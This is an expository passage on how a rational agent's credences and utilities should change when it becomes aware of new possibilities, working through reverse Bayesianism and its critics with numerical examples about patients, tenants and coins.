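# Beliefs versus Values as What Changes When Awareness Grows

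## What is awareness growth, and what are an agent's beliefs and values?

Awareness growth happens when an agent conceives of a possibility it had not considered before, or distinguishes possibilities it had treated as one. For example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat realises for the first time that the landlord might sell the one they rent. Early industrialists could not have considered a global greenhouse effect in their plans, because the idea was beyond the science of their day. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson count both as cases of limited awareness, although the tenant had a lapse of attention and the industrialists lacked a concept. They define an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

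When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, economists and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) have mostly asked how strongly it should now believe the old possibilities and the new one. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, have worried about ontological crises, in which an agent adopts a new model of the world but its goal refers to things that the new model does not contain. The first problem concerns beliefs and the second concerns values. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, defines both terms precisely.

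### Acts, states and outcomes

The usual way to set out a decision goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who divided it into states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world might be, which the agent cannot control. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. An act is an option that yields one outcome in each state, so Savage treated it formally as a function from states to outcomes. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, illustrates the scheme with someone who can walk or take the bus to an appointment. The two states are heavy traffic and light traffic. The bus arrives very late if traffic is heavy and early if it is light, and the ticket costs the same either way. Walking gets the traveller there a little late in both states.

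To choose, the traveller needs a credence for each state, that is, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Credences are never negative, and over a complete set of mutually exclusive states they add up to one. A traditional argument for these constraints treats credences as betting odds: an agent whose odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The traveller also needs a utility for each outcome, a number for how good that outcome is by the traveller's own lights. The expected utility of an act is then the average of its utilities, with the credences as weights:

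EU(act) = P(S₁) × U(outcome in S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(outcome in Sₙ)

Standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. Bradley gives heavy traffic a credence of 0.5, the late bus a utility of −2, the early bus 1 and the walk −1. The bus has an expected utility of −0.5 and the walk −1, so the traveller should take the bus. If the credence in heavy traffic were above two thirds, the traveller should walk.

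An agent's beliefs here are its credences, and its values are its utilities. The formula separates them only if, as Savage required, how good an outcome is does not depend on the state in which it occurs. Bradley shows that this condition easily fails. Someone who buys health insurance may describe the outcomes as sums of money, but a given sum may be worth more to a sick person, who has services to pay for, or less, if illness spoils the enjoyment of it. Savage's remedy was to describe outcomes fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. Human agents can seldom do that, and an agent who has not thought of something that matters cannot.

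### Why utilities have no natural zero or unit

Bradley's −2 for the late bus means nothing by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why with three holidays, which a traveller ranks from worst to best as Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff. Any three rising numbers would record that ranking, but they would not be enough to compute expected utilities, because the choice of numbers can change which gamble has the higher average. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If the 5 becomes a 10, the outcomes keep the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5, which is higher than the first.

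Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to get more information. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75, and if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Each number on the second scale is four times the corresponding number on the first, plus one.

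A change of this sort, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number *a* and adds the same number *b*, is an affine transformation. It cannot alter a choice. Since the credences add up to one, the expected utility of every act also becomes *a* times its old value plus *b*, so the acts stay in the same order. Conversely, any two utility scales that fit the same preferences over gambles differ by an affine transformation. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but if today's rise in temperature was twice yesterday's on one scale, it was twice yesterday's on the other. For utilities, too, only the order and the ratios of differences are meaningful.

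So an outcome has no absolute utility. We also can't compare two people's utilities without further assumptions, because two people may accept exactly the same gambles even though one loves Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option. A similar problem arises when we compare one person's utilities on two dates. If an outcome's utility has gone from 10 to 41, the person may value it quite differently or may only have changed scales.

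### Learning and awareness growth

Ordinary learning rules out possibilities that the agent had already conceived. The philosopher Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, takes someone who is wondering about the politics of a friend, Jan, and gives credence 3/12 to Jan's being a liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative. This person then learns for certain that Jan is not a conservative. The standard rule for such cases is conditionalisation. If E is the evidence and X any proposition, then

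new credence in X = P(X and E) / P(E)

Here P(E) is 5/12, so the probability of liberal rises to 3/5, centrist rises to 2/5 and conservative drops to 0. The rule changes beliefs only as much as the evidence requires. Liberal is still one and a half times as likely as centrist, because the evidence doesn't favor either over the other.

Suppose instead that the person learns nothing about Jan but acquires the concept *leftist*. This is an expansion, because Jan's being a leftist is a fourth possibility that lies outside the three old ones. In a refinement, the new possibilities lie inside the old ones. Suppose someone sorts people only into left and right, has credence 4/5 that Jan is on the left, and then discovers that politics also has a social axis. "Left" now divides into left-libertarian and left-authoritarian, and "right" divides in the same way.

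Actual cases can mix the two. The tenant may think of the landlord selling (an expansion) and of interest rates changing (a refinement) in the same afternoon. Agents can also drop possibilities, as when a believer in homeopathy stops counting it among the physical treatments for a condition. Most work on the subject does not address such losses.

An agent can be unaware of outcomes as well as states, which is important when comparing beliefs with values. In *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, Dietrich (2018) complains that the literature has looked almost exclusively at states. His example for states is a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner may never have thought of a tsunami, or may have thought of one without distinguishing a wave from the east from a wave from the west. Awareness of outcomes can be limited in the same two ways. A cook may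 overlook how salty a dish will be, and nobody can conceive of a flavour unlike any they have ever tasted. On Dietrich's account, an agent at each level of awareness has credences only over the states it then conceives and utilities only over the outcomes it then conceives. When its awareness grows, it may therefore need new credences, new utilities, or both.

### Why conditionalisation cannot do the job

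To calculate a new credence in "Jan is a leftist", conditionalisation needs the old credence in "Jan is a leftist and E" as its numerator. The person has no such credence, because "Jan is a leftist" was not among the propositions to which they assigned credences. There is not really an E either, since the person learned no fact about Jan. One could condition on something trivial, such as "Jan is whatever Jan is", but that already had credence 1, so conditioning on it leaves every old credence unchanged. Those credences already add up to one, which leaves none for the new proposition.

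Treating *leftist* as having had credence 0 all along does not help, because conditionalisation can never raise a credence from zero. The numerator stays at zero whatever the evidence. Even if Jan joined a leftist party and stood for election on its list, a person who had given those events positive credence beforehand would have to go on believing that Jan is not a leftist.

Refinement looks easier, because the two kinds of left-winger can share the 4/5 that used to belong to "left". But the old credences don't show how to divide it, and it is a further question whether "left" should keep its 4/5 at all. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that both difficulties arise because Bayesian learning, the family of rules that includes conditionalisation, changes the probabilities over a given space of possibilities, whereas awareness growth changes the space.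 Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, likewise holds that orthodox Bayesianism has no answer here, since it treats all learning as updating prior beliefs.

An obvious repair is to have the agent set aside some credence in advance for "none of the above". Any expansion then becomes a refinement of this catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all makes sense from the agent's perspective. To understand "all the other ways the world might be", the agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those it cannot articulate. They add that some agents are unaware of their own unawareness and entertain no such proposition. By contrast, De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the usual case against catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth, which it represents as a gain in the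 agent's ability to distinguish possibilities.

Even if every case of awareness growth is a refinement, that alone does not determine the credence in the new proposition. Someone who had reserved a credence of 0.1 for "none of the above" and now thinks of *leftist* must still decide how much of the 0.1 *leftist* should get. Conditionalisation could settle this only if the person already had a credence in the finer proposition, and they did not.

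### A patient and two treatments

This example and its numbers are invented. A patient must choose between a new treatment and an old one. The patient thinks the new treatment will cure the illness, relieve the symptoms, or do nothing, depending on how the body responds. The old treatment is certain to relieve the symptoms.

| | Full response (credence 0.5) | Partial response (credence 0.3) | No response (credence 0.2) | Expected utility |
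|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | cured: 10 | relieved: 6 | uncured: 0 | 6.8 |
| Old treatment | relieved: 6 | relieved: 6 | relieved: 6 | 6 |

The new treatment scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.8, so the patient should take it. The 6 for relief has the same kind of meaning as Bangkok's three quarters. It means the patient is indifferent between sure relief and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of a cure and a 0.4 chance of staying ill. Multiplying every utility by four and adding one changes the utilities to 41, 25 and 1 and the treatments' scores to 28.2 and 25. The new treatment still scores higher, and the step from relieved to cured is still two thirds as large as the step from uncured to relieved.

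*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) uses a similar pair of medications, one established and one just approved. Each may succeed or fail, and may have long-term side effects that nobody has foreseen. A state specifies what each medication would do, so there are four states, or nine once "none of the above" is added to success and failure. The paper's decision maker suspects that something is missing from the list, whereas the patient in the table believes that the table's three outcomes cover everything.

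Then it occurs to the patient that the new treatment might have a lasting side effect. The patient has no evidence that it does, but now takes the possibility into account. We can describe this change as an expansion if "cured" always meant a cure without a lasting side effect, so that a cure with one is a fourth outcome. We can also describe it as a refinement if "cured" covered both cases and now splits in two.

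The old credences, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sum to 1, so the agent must lower at least one of them to give the side effect any probability. The best-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, would keep the credences in the old outcomes in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2.

When awareness grows, the new outcome needs a utility, and the utilities of the old outcomes may change too. A patient who has begun to think about lasting damage may no longer find a cure so much better than relief. Because the utility scale is arbitrary, we can detect such a change by checking whether the difference in utility between relieved and cured is still two thirds of the difference between uncured and relieved, not whether "cured" still has the number 10. An ontological crisis would go further, because nothing in the patient's new understanding of the illness would correspond to "cured".

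A fairly small shift in either credences or utilities would overturn the decision. If 0.08 of credence moves from "cured" to "uncured", the new treatment falls to 6 and ties with the old one. It also falls to 6 if the credences stay the same and the utility of a cure drops from 10 to 8.4, with relief still at 6 and no cure at 0. An observer who saw only the choice between the two treatments could not tell which shift had occurred. A small bet that pays out if the patient is cured would reveal it, provided that money is worth as much to the patient in sickness as in health. A patient whose credences had shifted would pay less for the bet than before, while one whose utilities had shifted would pay the same.

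## How should credences change when a new possibility comes into view?

To give the lasting side effect any credence, the patient has to take some away from the three old outcomes. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2013, proposed taking the same fraction from each. If P stands for the agent's credences before its awareness grows and P⁺ for its credences afterwards, then for any two old states A and B that the agent thought possible,

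P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the patient gives a credence of 0.2 to a cure with a lasting side effect. That leaves 0.8 for the old outcomes, so the patient multiplies each of their credences by 0.8. A cure without the side effect goes from 0.5 to 0.4, relief from 0.3 to 0.24 and no response from 0.2 to 0.16, and their ratio stays 5 to 3 to 2. If the patient then learned for certain that the side effect would not occur, conditionalisation would divide each of these credences by 0.8 and return them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rule gets its name because it reverses conditionalisation.

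### The choices behind the rule

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. Their agent builds its states from a list of acts and a list of outcomes, and each state specifies which outcome each act would have. The patient has two treatments and three outcomes, which makes nine conceivable states. Because the patient is certain that the old treatment relieves the symptoms, they give credence to only three of the nine states. A fourth outcome raises the number to sixteen, and the patient now also gives credence to one of the new states, in which the new treatment cures but causes lasting damage and the old one relieves the symptoms.

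Five of the axioms are the standard ones for an expected utility maximiser, and they apply separately at each level of awareness. Two more connect the levels. *Invariant risk preferences* requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old outcomes as it did before, which keeps the old utilities fixed up to a change of scale. *Awareness consistency* applies when any two acts defined on the old states are extended to the new states so that both have the same outcome in each new state. The agent must prefer the first extended act to the second exactly when it preferred the first original act to the second. The reasoning resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, because states in which two acts lead to the same outcome give no reason to choose between them.

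Two betting tickets show how awareness consistency fixes the ratios between credences. The first gives the patient a 60 per cent chance of a prize if the new treatment cures, and the second gives the prize for certain if the treatment only relieves. With credences of 0.5 in a cure and 0.3 in relief, the patient has a 0.3 chance of the prize with either ticket and so is indifferent between them. Suppose the patient then thinks of the side effect, and both tickets pay nothing if it occurs. Awareness consistency requires the patient to remain indifferent, so the new credence in relief must still be six tenths of the new credence in a cure, as with 0.24 and 0.40.

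The general proof works in the same way. The two extended acts have the same outcomes in the new states, so those terms cancel when we compare expected utilities. The preference between the acts then depends only on their outcomes in the old states, weighted by the new credences, and it must match the preference under the old credences for every pair of acts. Only one probability function over the old states can represent all those preferences, so the new credences in the old states, divided by their total, must equal the old credences.

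Because the result is an equivalence, awareness consistency gives someone who doubts the rule little independent reason to accept it. A patient who thinks the discovery makes a cure more likely relative to relief will no longer be indifferent between the tickets, and so will reject the axiom.

Karni and Vierø apply the same approach to two other kinds of discovery. If the patient hears of a third treatment, each old state splits into finer ones, because a state must now also specify what the third treatment would do. The credences of the finer states add up to the credence of the old state they replace. The other kind of discovery is a new link between a known act and a known outcome. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. On Karni and Vierø's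 account, the doctors could conceive of such a link but gave it no credence. Conditionalisation cannot raise a credence from zero, but the ratio rule lets the agent give the link some credence by reducing all other credences in proportion. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theorem to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

### How much credence the new possibility gets

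The rule does not determine the figure of 0.2. The patient could give the side effect a credence of 0.01 or 0.9 and still satisfy the rule, and the decision may depend on this number. Suppose the patient regards a cure with lasting damage as no better than staying ill, so that its utility is 0, and the other utilities stay the same. If q is the credence in the side effect, the new treatment has an expected utility of 6.8 × (1 − q), which exceeds the old treatment's 6 only if q is below about 0.12. At q = 0.2 the new treatment's expected utility is 5.44, so the patient should choose the old treatment.

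Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory leaves just as much open, since it does not determine the credences an agent starts with. Economists infer those from the agent's choices, and they can infer the new credence in the same way. The rule then yields predictions. If the patient's bets reveal a credence of 0.40 in a cure without damage, the rule predicts 0.24 for relief and 0.16 for no response, which leaves 0.20 for the side effect. This reply is more satisfactory for an economist who wants to predict the patient's behaviour than for the patient, who wants to know how seriously to take the side effect.

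An agent that has reserved credence for the unknown has slightly more guidance. In an example from Schipper's *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025), someone drawing balls from an urn has credence 1/2 in red, 1/4 in blue and 1/4 in some new colour. When green turns up, its credence comes out of the 1/4 for new colours, and the credences in red and blue do not change. The rule still does not determine how much of that 1/4 goes to green.

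### Carrying over conditional credences

Philosophers usually assign credences to propositions, such as "it will rain", which may overlap. Bradley's version of the rule, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, uses conditional credences. It requires that the agent's new credence in an old proposition, given that one of the old possibilities is true, equal the agent's old credence in that proposition.

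P⁺(A | old possibilities) = P(A)

His example is tomorrow's weather, which may be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold. If you realise that it may also be humid or not humid, the old possibilities still cover everything, so a credence of 0.2 in "cold and cloudy" stays at 0.2 and is divided between the humid and non-humid cases. If you realise instead that it may be misty, which we suppose excludes the other four conditions, the old possibilities no longer cover everything, and your credences in them must all fall. Someone who thought cold rain four times as likely as cold snow should still think so.

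In a later reply to critics, *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) defends this as a form of conservatism. An agent should not revise an attitude without a reason, and merely conceiving of a new possibility does not change the reasons for and against the old ones. He gives the example of a bettor who has carefully worked out the chances of Speedy and Steady, the only two horses in a race, and hears at the last minute that a third horse is running. Knowing nothing about the third horse, the bettor has no reason to change the odds of Speedy against Steady. If horses run differently in a larger field, the bettor has also learned something about the first two, so the case involves more than awareness growth.

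Steele and Stefánsson limit the rule to pairs of incompatible *basic* propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or". Without this restriction, the rule would have to preserve the ratio of the credence in "rainy" to the credence in "not rainy". Those credences always add up to one, so neither could ever change, and the credence in rain could not fall to make room for mist. With the restriction, the rule looks sensible. In their example, a filmgoer knows that tonight's film is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that the language may be easy or difficult. If German seemed twice as likely as French before, it is hard to see why that realisation alone should change the ratio.

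### When evidence arrives at the same time

People often learn something as they become aware of a new possibility. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, describes a patient whose symptoms could come from disease A, B or C, and who assigns these credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor then explains that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient lacks the markers of C2. The patient had never assigned a credence to "A, B or C1", so cannot conditionalise on it.

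Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, treats the change as if it had two steps. The patient first extends the old credences to the finer possibilities without altering them, for example by dividing C's 1/4 equally between C1 and C2. The patient then conditionalises as usual on the absence of C2, which gives A 4/7, B 2/7 and C1 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, because the evidence counts against neither, but C is now less likely relative to both. How much less depends on how the patient divided the 1/4, which the rule leaves open. If no evidence arrives, the second step changes nothing and extended Bayesianism reduces to reverse Bayesianism.

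The rule can also be stated in terms of bets, without the intermediate step. If a patient prefers a bet on one event to a bet on another and later reverses this preference, the evidence must have ruled out some part of the event they first preferred to bet on. Here the patient could switch from insuring against C to insuring against A, but not from insuring against "A or B" to insuring against C.

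In some cases these constraints almost disappear. Suppose the filmgoer becomes aware of the difference between easy and difficult language and immediately learns that tonight's film is easy. This evidence rules out part of every old possibility. Piermont proves that the only remaining requirement is that whatever had a credence of zero must keep it. A filmgoer who thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely could become almost certain of a thriller without violating this requirement. Piermont compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts, since they can change how an agent sees everything it had considered before.

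### The other tenant and the other tails

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) found cases in which the ratios change even though the agent seems to learn nothing else. In one, a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower. The guest has credence 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so the guest also has credence 0.5 that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to the guest that another tenant might live there.

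"Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal credences, so if the rule covers both, they must stay equal. But if the other tenant is singing, then a tenant is singing and Bob is not, so the guest must give this new possibility zero credence. Limiting the rule to incompatible propositions does not help. "The landlord is singing" and "a tenant is singing" are incompatible and cover every case, so they stay at 0.5 each. "The landlord is singing" and "Bob is singing" are also incompatible and started out equal, so "Bob is singing" must have credence 0.5 too, which again leaves zero for the other tenant.

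Intuitively, the landlord and Bob should each lose the same amount of credence. If the other tenant gets 0.2, each of them drops to 0.4, and the credence that some tenant is singing rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A restriction that Steele and Stefánsson proposed in a 2019 manuscript allows this. It requires the ratio of A to B to stay the same only if the new possibility is *evidentially irrelevant* to A versus B, meaning that it is incompatible with both, or that A and B keep their old ratio if we suppose it true. The other tenant's singing is incompatible with both the landlord's and Bob's, so their ratio stays the same. But if the other tenant is singing, then a tenant is certainly singing and the landlord is not, so the ratio between "a tenant is singing" and "the landlord is singing" may change.

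In Mahtani's next version of the story, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so your credence is 0.5 in each of heads, tails and a lion. You then discover that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the restricted rule again requires your credences in them to stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads falls to 0.4 and tails rises to 0.6. But a second design for the tails side does not make a fair coin land tails more often. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the credence in Stonehenge should come only from the lion.

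| | Before | After, if the new possibility gets 0.2 | Ratio that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | landlord to Bob |
| Coin toss | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 | heads to tails |

In both cases the old credences are the same, the old propositions stand in the same logical relations, and the new possibility enters at the same place. Any rule based only on these facts must give the same answer for both. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction is likely to rescue reverse Bayesianism.

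The cases differ in which old possibilities lose credence to the new one. The other tenant is an alternative to both the landlord and Bob as an explanation of the singing, so both lose the same proportion of their credence and the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio of the landlord to "a tenant is singing" changes, because the credence that the landlord loses goes to a tenant. Stonehenge is another design for the same side of the coin as the lion, so it takes credence from the lion and none from heads. This changes the ratio of heads to the lion, but the ratio of heads to tails stays the same because the credence moves only within tails.

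### Inference from the new possibility

Steele and Stefánsson also reject the rule as a general requirement, but they use a different kind of counterexample. As Bradley describes these cases, a new possibility prompts the agent to make inquiries or inferences that change the old ratios. Extending the patient example can illustrate this. Having thought of lasting damage, the patient remembers that the clinic asked every candidate for the new treatment to fill in a long questionnaire about old injuries, which seemed pointless at the time. The patient now takes this as a sign that the doctors consider the treatment powerful, and thinks a powerful treatment is more likely to cure than to do nothing. The patient might reasonably settle on 0.5 for a cure without damage, 0.2 for relief, 0.1 for no response and 0.2 for a cure with damage. A cure without damage was two and a half times as likely as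 no response, and is now five times as likely.

Steele and Stefánsson trace the trouble with reverse Bayesianism to the idea of a conservative change. When an agent conditionalises, the evidence directly raises one credence to one, and the credences conditional on that evidence stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth cannot be separated into two such parts, because a new space of possibilities also changes how the agent understands the relations between its old propositions. They accept that the arguments for reverse Bayesianism are sound within the models that economists and philosophers built for them. In Karni and Vierø's model, for example, the states that a new outcome creates are incompatible with the old ones by construction. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, also depart from reverse Bayesianism. They model agents who can reason about their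 own lack of awareness, and they point out that telling someone about a new possibility may give them information as well as awareness.

### Replies to the counterexamples

Bradley calls Mahtani's objection "completely sound" and shows that it applies generally. Suppose an agent has considered only L and R and now thinks of a third possibility, M. Adding M expands the pair "L or R", so the ratio of the agent's credence in L to that in R should stay the same. But it also refines the pair "L or not L", because "not L" now divides into R and M, so the ratio of L to not-L should stay the same too. Both ratios can stay the same only if M gets a credence of zero.

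His solution, which he takes from Roussos, is to add a step before applying the rule. The agent must first choose an *embedding*, which matches each old proposition with a counterpart among the new ones. The old proposition "a tenant is singing" could correspond to "Bob is singing" or to "Bob or the other tenant is singing", and the contradiction arises only if we use both counterparts at once. The guest should choose the first, and in the coin case "tails" should cover both designs. The rule then gives the intuitive answer in each case. Roussos divides awareness growth into *awareness revision*, in which the agent works out how its old possibilities fit into the new set, and *belief extension*, in which it assigns credences. He holds that we need a theory of awareness revision before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for belief extension.

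Bradley handles Steele and Stefánsson's examples by treating inference as a separate, later stage. On his account, the patient first arrives at 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16 and then reconsiders in light of the questionnaire. This separates the effect of the new idea from the effect of further thought, but it makes the rule very hard to refute, since a defender can attribute any change in the ratios to the second stage. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, the two stages also have no clear boundary, because seeing how a new possibility relates to the old ones is part of becoming aware of it.

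Mahtani's own solution is to say that agents have attitudes towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. Suppose the guest learns of the other tenant when the singer shouts a complaint about the water. A guest on a first visit to what looks like communal housing would be mildly interested, while a close friend who has often stayed in the flat and never heard of anyone else living there would be astonished. We could not explain this difference if neither had any prior attitude towards there being another tenant. On Mahtani's view, these attitudes also determine how credences change. If they amount to credences, and new evidence brings the possibility to mind, ordinary conditionalisation is enough.

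Bradley objects that a disposition to bet does not justify a belief. Someone might be disposed to accept even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with *q*, but this gives them no reason, when they first hear of quetzals, to have a credence of 0.5 that quetzals can fly. He also argues that Mahtani concentrates on possibilities that people could easily conceive of if prompted. The ancient Egyptians had no attitude towards smartphone battery life because they lacked the concepts to form one. Mahtani sets radically new concepts aside, so the two views partly concern different cases. Both accept that the old credences in the old propositions are not enough to determine the new ones.

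The patient's decision can depend on what "cured" in the old table corresponds to. If it corresponds to "cured without lasting damage", as assumed in calculating 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16, the new treatment is better than the old one when a cure with damage has a utility above 2.8. If it corresponds to "cured, with or without damage", relief and no response keep their probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the 0.5 for a cure splits into 0.3 without damage and 0.2 with it. The new treatment is then better only if a cure with damage has a utility above 6. A patient who assigns it a utility of 4 should therefore take the new treatment on the first embedding and the old one on the second.

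The source of the original 0.5 should settle the choice. If the patient took it from a trial whose researchers counted everyone who got rid of the illness, whatever else happened to them, the 0.5 already includes the damaged patients and the second embedding is right. If the researchers left damaged patients out of their figures, the proportions among the others still hold and the first embedding is right.

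### A requirement, a default or one policy among several

Bradley says that the rule needs reformulating to include the embedding, and that we still lack an account of what makes one embedding better than another. Until we have one, the rule works best as a default for cases like the third horse, where the new possibility competes equally with all the old ones and gives no evidence about them. Even there, it offers guidance only if the agent has independent grounds for the embedding, such as the fairness of a coin or the way researchers compiled a trial. An agent who picks an embedding by asking which ratios should stay the same is assuming what the rule was meant to determine. Pettigrew holds the more permissive view that awareness growth constrains an agent's credences much less than new evidence does.

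Schipper raises a different doubt, about agents who are not fully sure of their original credences. Suppose an agent has 0.9 confidence in a set of credences that gives some event 1/2, and 0.1 confidence in a set that gives it 2/3. It adopts the set it trusts most, so its credence in the event is 1/2. When its awareness grows, it must extend each set to the finer possibilities, which reverse Bayesianism allows in many ways. If the agent spreads its 0.9 evenly over ten extensions of the first set and puts its 0.1 on one extension of the second, each of the ten gets only 0.09. The agent now trusts the extension of the second set most, so its credence in the event jumps to 2/3 even though it followed reverse Bayesianism at every step. The jump depends on adopting a single set. An agent that averaged the two would have a credence of about 0.52 both before and after.

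Schipper suspects that the rule suits ordinary discoveries better than transformative ones, which undermine the agent's basis for its old credences. He still expects economists to use it more. A seller designing a menu of contracts, for instance, needs to know how the best menu changes when customers become aware of more possibilities, and the answer often depends on probability ratios that the rule holds fixed. He compares this use to the assumption that all players in a game start with the same credences, which theorists often make to isolate the effect of information, whether or not it is realistic.

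## Why do most economic models change the credences and keep the utilities fixed?

A patient who follows reverse Bayesianism after thinking of the lasting side effect changes their credences in the three old outcomes, but still gives a cure a utility of 10, relief 6 and no response 0. The thought of lasting damage might also make a cure seem only slightly better than relief, but economists have mostly left that possibility out. Dietrich calls two models seminal, Karni and Vierø's and the one in Ahn and Ergin's *Framing Contingencies* (2010), and points out that both revise only the probabilities.

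### Where the assumption enters

In Ahn and Ergin's model, an agent's beliefs depend on how the possibilities are described. A description is a list of events that do not overlap and together cover every state. The agent gives each event a weight, and its credence in a listed event is that event's weight divided by the total weight of the list. An event can weigh less than its parts do together. Suppose someone considering hospital insurance gives a weight of 4 to staying out of hospital and 1 to a hospital stay. Their credence in a stay is 0.2. If the insurer's form then lists stays for accidents and for illnesses separately, and each has a weight of 1, their credence in a stay rises to 2/6, or one third. In a 2007 draft, Ahn and Ergin offered unforeseen contingencies as one interpretation of the model, in which an event gets its own weight only once it is listed.

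The agent uses the same utility function under every description. The descriptions differ only in how they divide the states, so no new outcome needs a utility, and Karni and Vierø note that the model cannot represent the discovery of one. The form might make a hospital stay seem worse as well as more likely, but the model would treat the whole effect as a change of belief. Under Karni and Vierø's own rule for splitting states, the credence in a hospital stay would remain 0.2.

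Karni and Vierø do allow new outcomes, so they need an explicit assumption about the old ones, which they call the axiom of invariant risk preferences. If an agent prefers one of two gambles over old outcomes before its awareness grows, it must still prefer that gamble afterwards. The patient was indifferent between certain relief and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of a cure and a 0.4 chance of staying ill. The axiom requires the patient to remain indifferent after thinking of the side effect, so the utility of relief must still lie six tenths of the way from that of staying ill to that of a cure.

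Preferences over gambles determine utilities only up to an affine transformation, so the economist can choose a scale on which the old outcomes keep their old utilities. The new utility function is then the old one extended to the side effect, whose utility the axiom does not restrict.

In *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018) later proved that the axiom of invariant risk preferences follows from awareness consistency and the standard axioms for an expected utility maximiser. To see why, suppose the patient prefers gamble *p* to gamble *q*, both over the old outcomes. One ticket gives *p* in all the old states and another gives *q*, and both give the same thing if the side effect occurs. By awareness consistency, the patient must still prefer the ticket with *p* after the discovery. Since the tickets differ only in the old states, the patient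 prefers *p* to *q* on the supposition that one of those states is the true one. One of the standard axioms, which Karni and Vierø call monotonicity, requires the agent to rank gambles the same way on any such supposition as it does outright. So the patient still prefers *p* to *q* outright.

Deriving the axiom leaves the assumption as strong as before, because awareness consistency already kept the utilities fixed. Suppose the patient keeps the credences in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2, but the utility of a cure drops from 10 to 8.4. Given the old states, the new treatment now ties with the old one instead of beating it. This violates awareness consistency, even though the ratios between the credences haven't changed. An economist who wants to let the utilities change therefore has to give up awareness consistency or one of the standard axioms.

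Karni and Vierø write in *Awareness of Unawareness* that nearly all work on unawareness assumes the axiom of invariant risk preferences, often without stating it. They cite two experiments from 2016. Ma and Schipper tested the axiom and could not reject it. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that people's attitudes to risk changed after exposure to a situation in which they did not know all the possible states. Ma and Schipper replied that those participants probably suspected they were still missing something, so the change may have come from their attitude to the unknown rather than to risk. So far, the experiments neither refute the axiom nor strongly support it.

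### Credence times utility

A patient's choices reveal less about their beliefs than they appear to. Suppose, for simplicity, that the new treatment either cures the patient or fails, and that someone offers the patient tickets that pay small sums depending on the result. The table gives the expected utility of three tickets for two patients. The first patient thinks a cure and a failure are equally likely and values a pound equally in either case. The second has a credence of 0.75 in a cure, but values a pound only a third as much if cured as if still sick, perhaps because a sick person has to pay for care.

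| Ticket | Pays if cured | Pays if not cured | First patient (0.5 and 0.5) | Second patient (0.75 and 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | £0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | £0 | £30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| C | £12 | £12 | 12 | 6 |

Both patients prefer B to C and C to A. The second patient's numbers are half the first's for every ticket of this kind, because 0.75 × 1/3 and 0.25 are both half of 0.5. So we can't tell the two patients apart by their choices among such tickets.

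The same trick works with any credences. Take an agent with credences P and a utility function U, and let Q be any other credences that are positive in the same states. Now define a separate utility function for each state S:

V_S(outcome) = U(outcome) × P(S) / Q(S)

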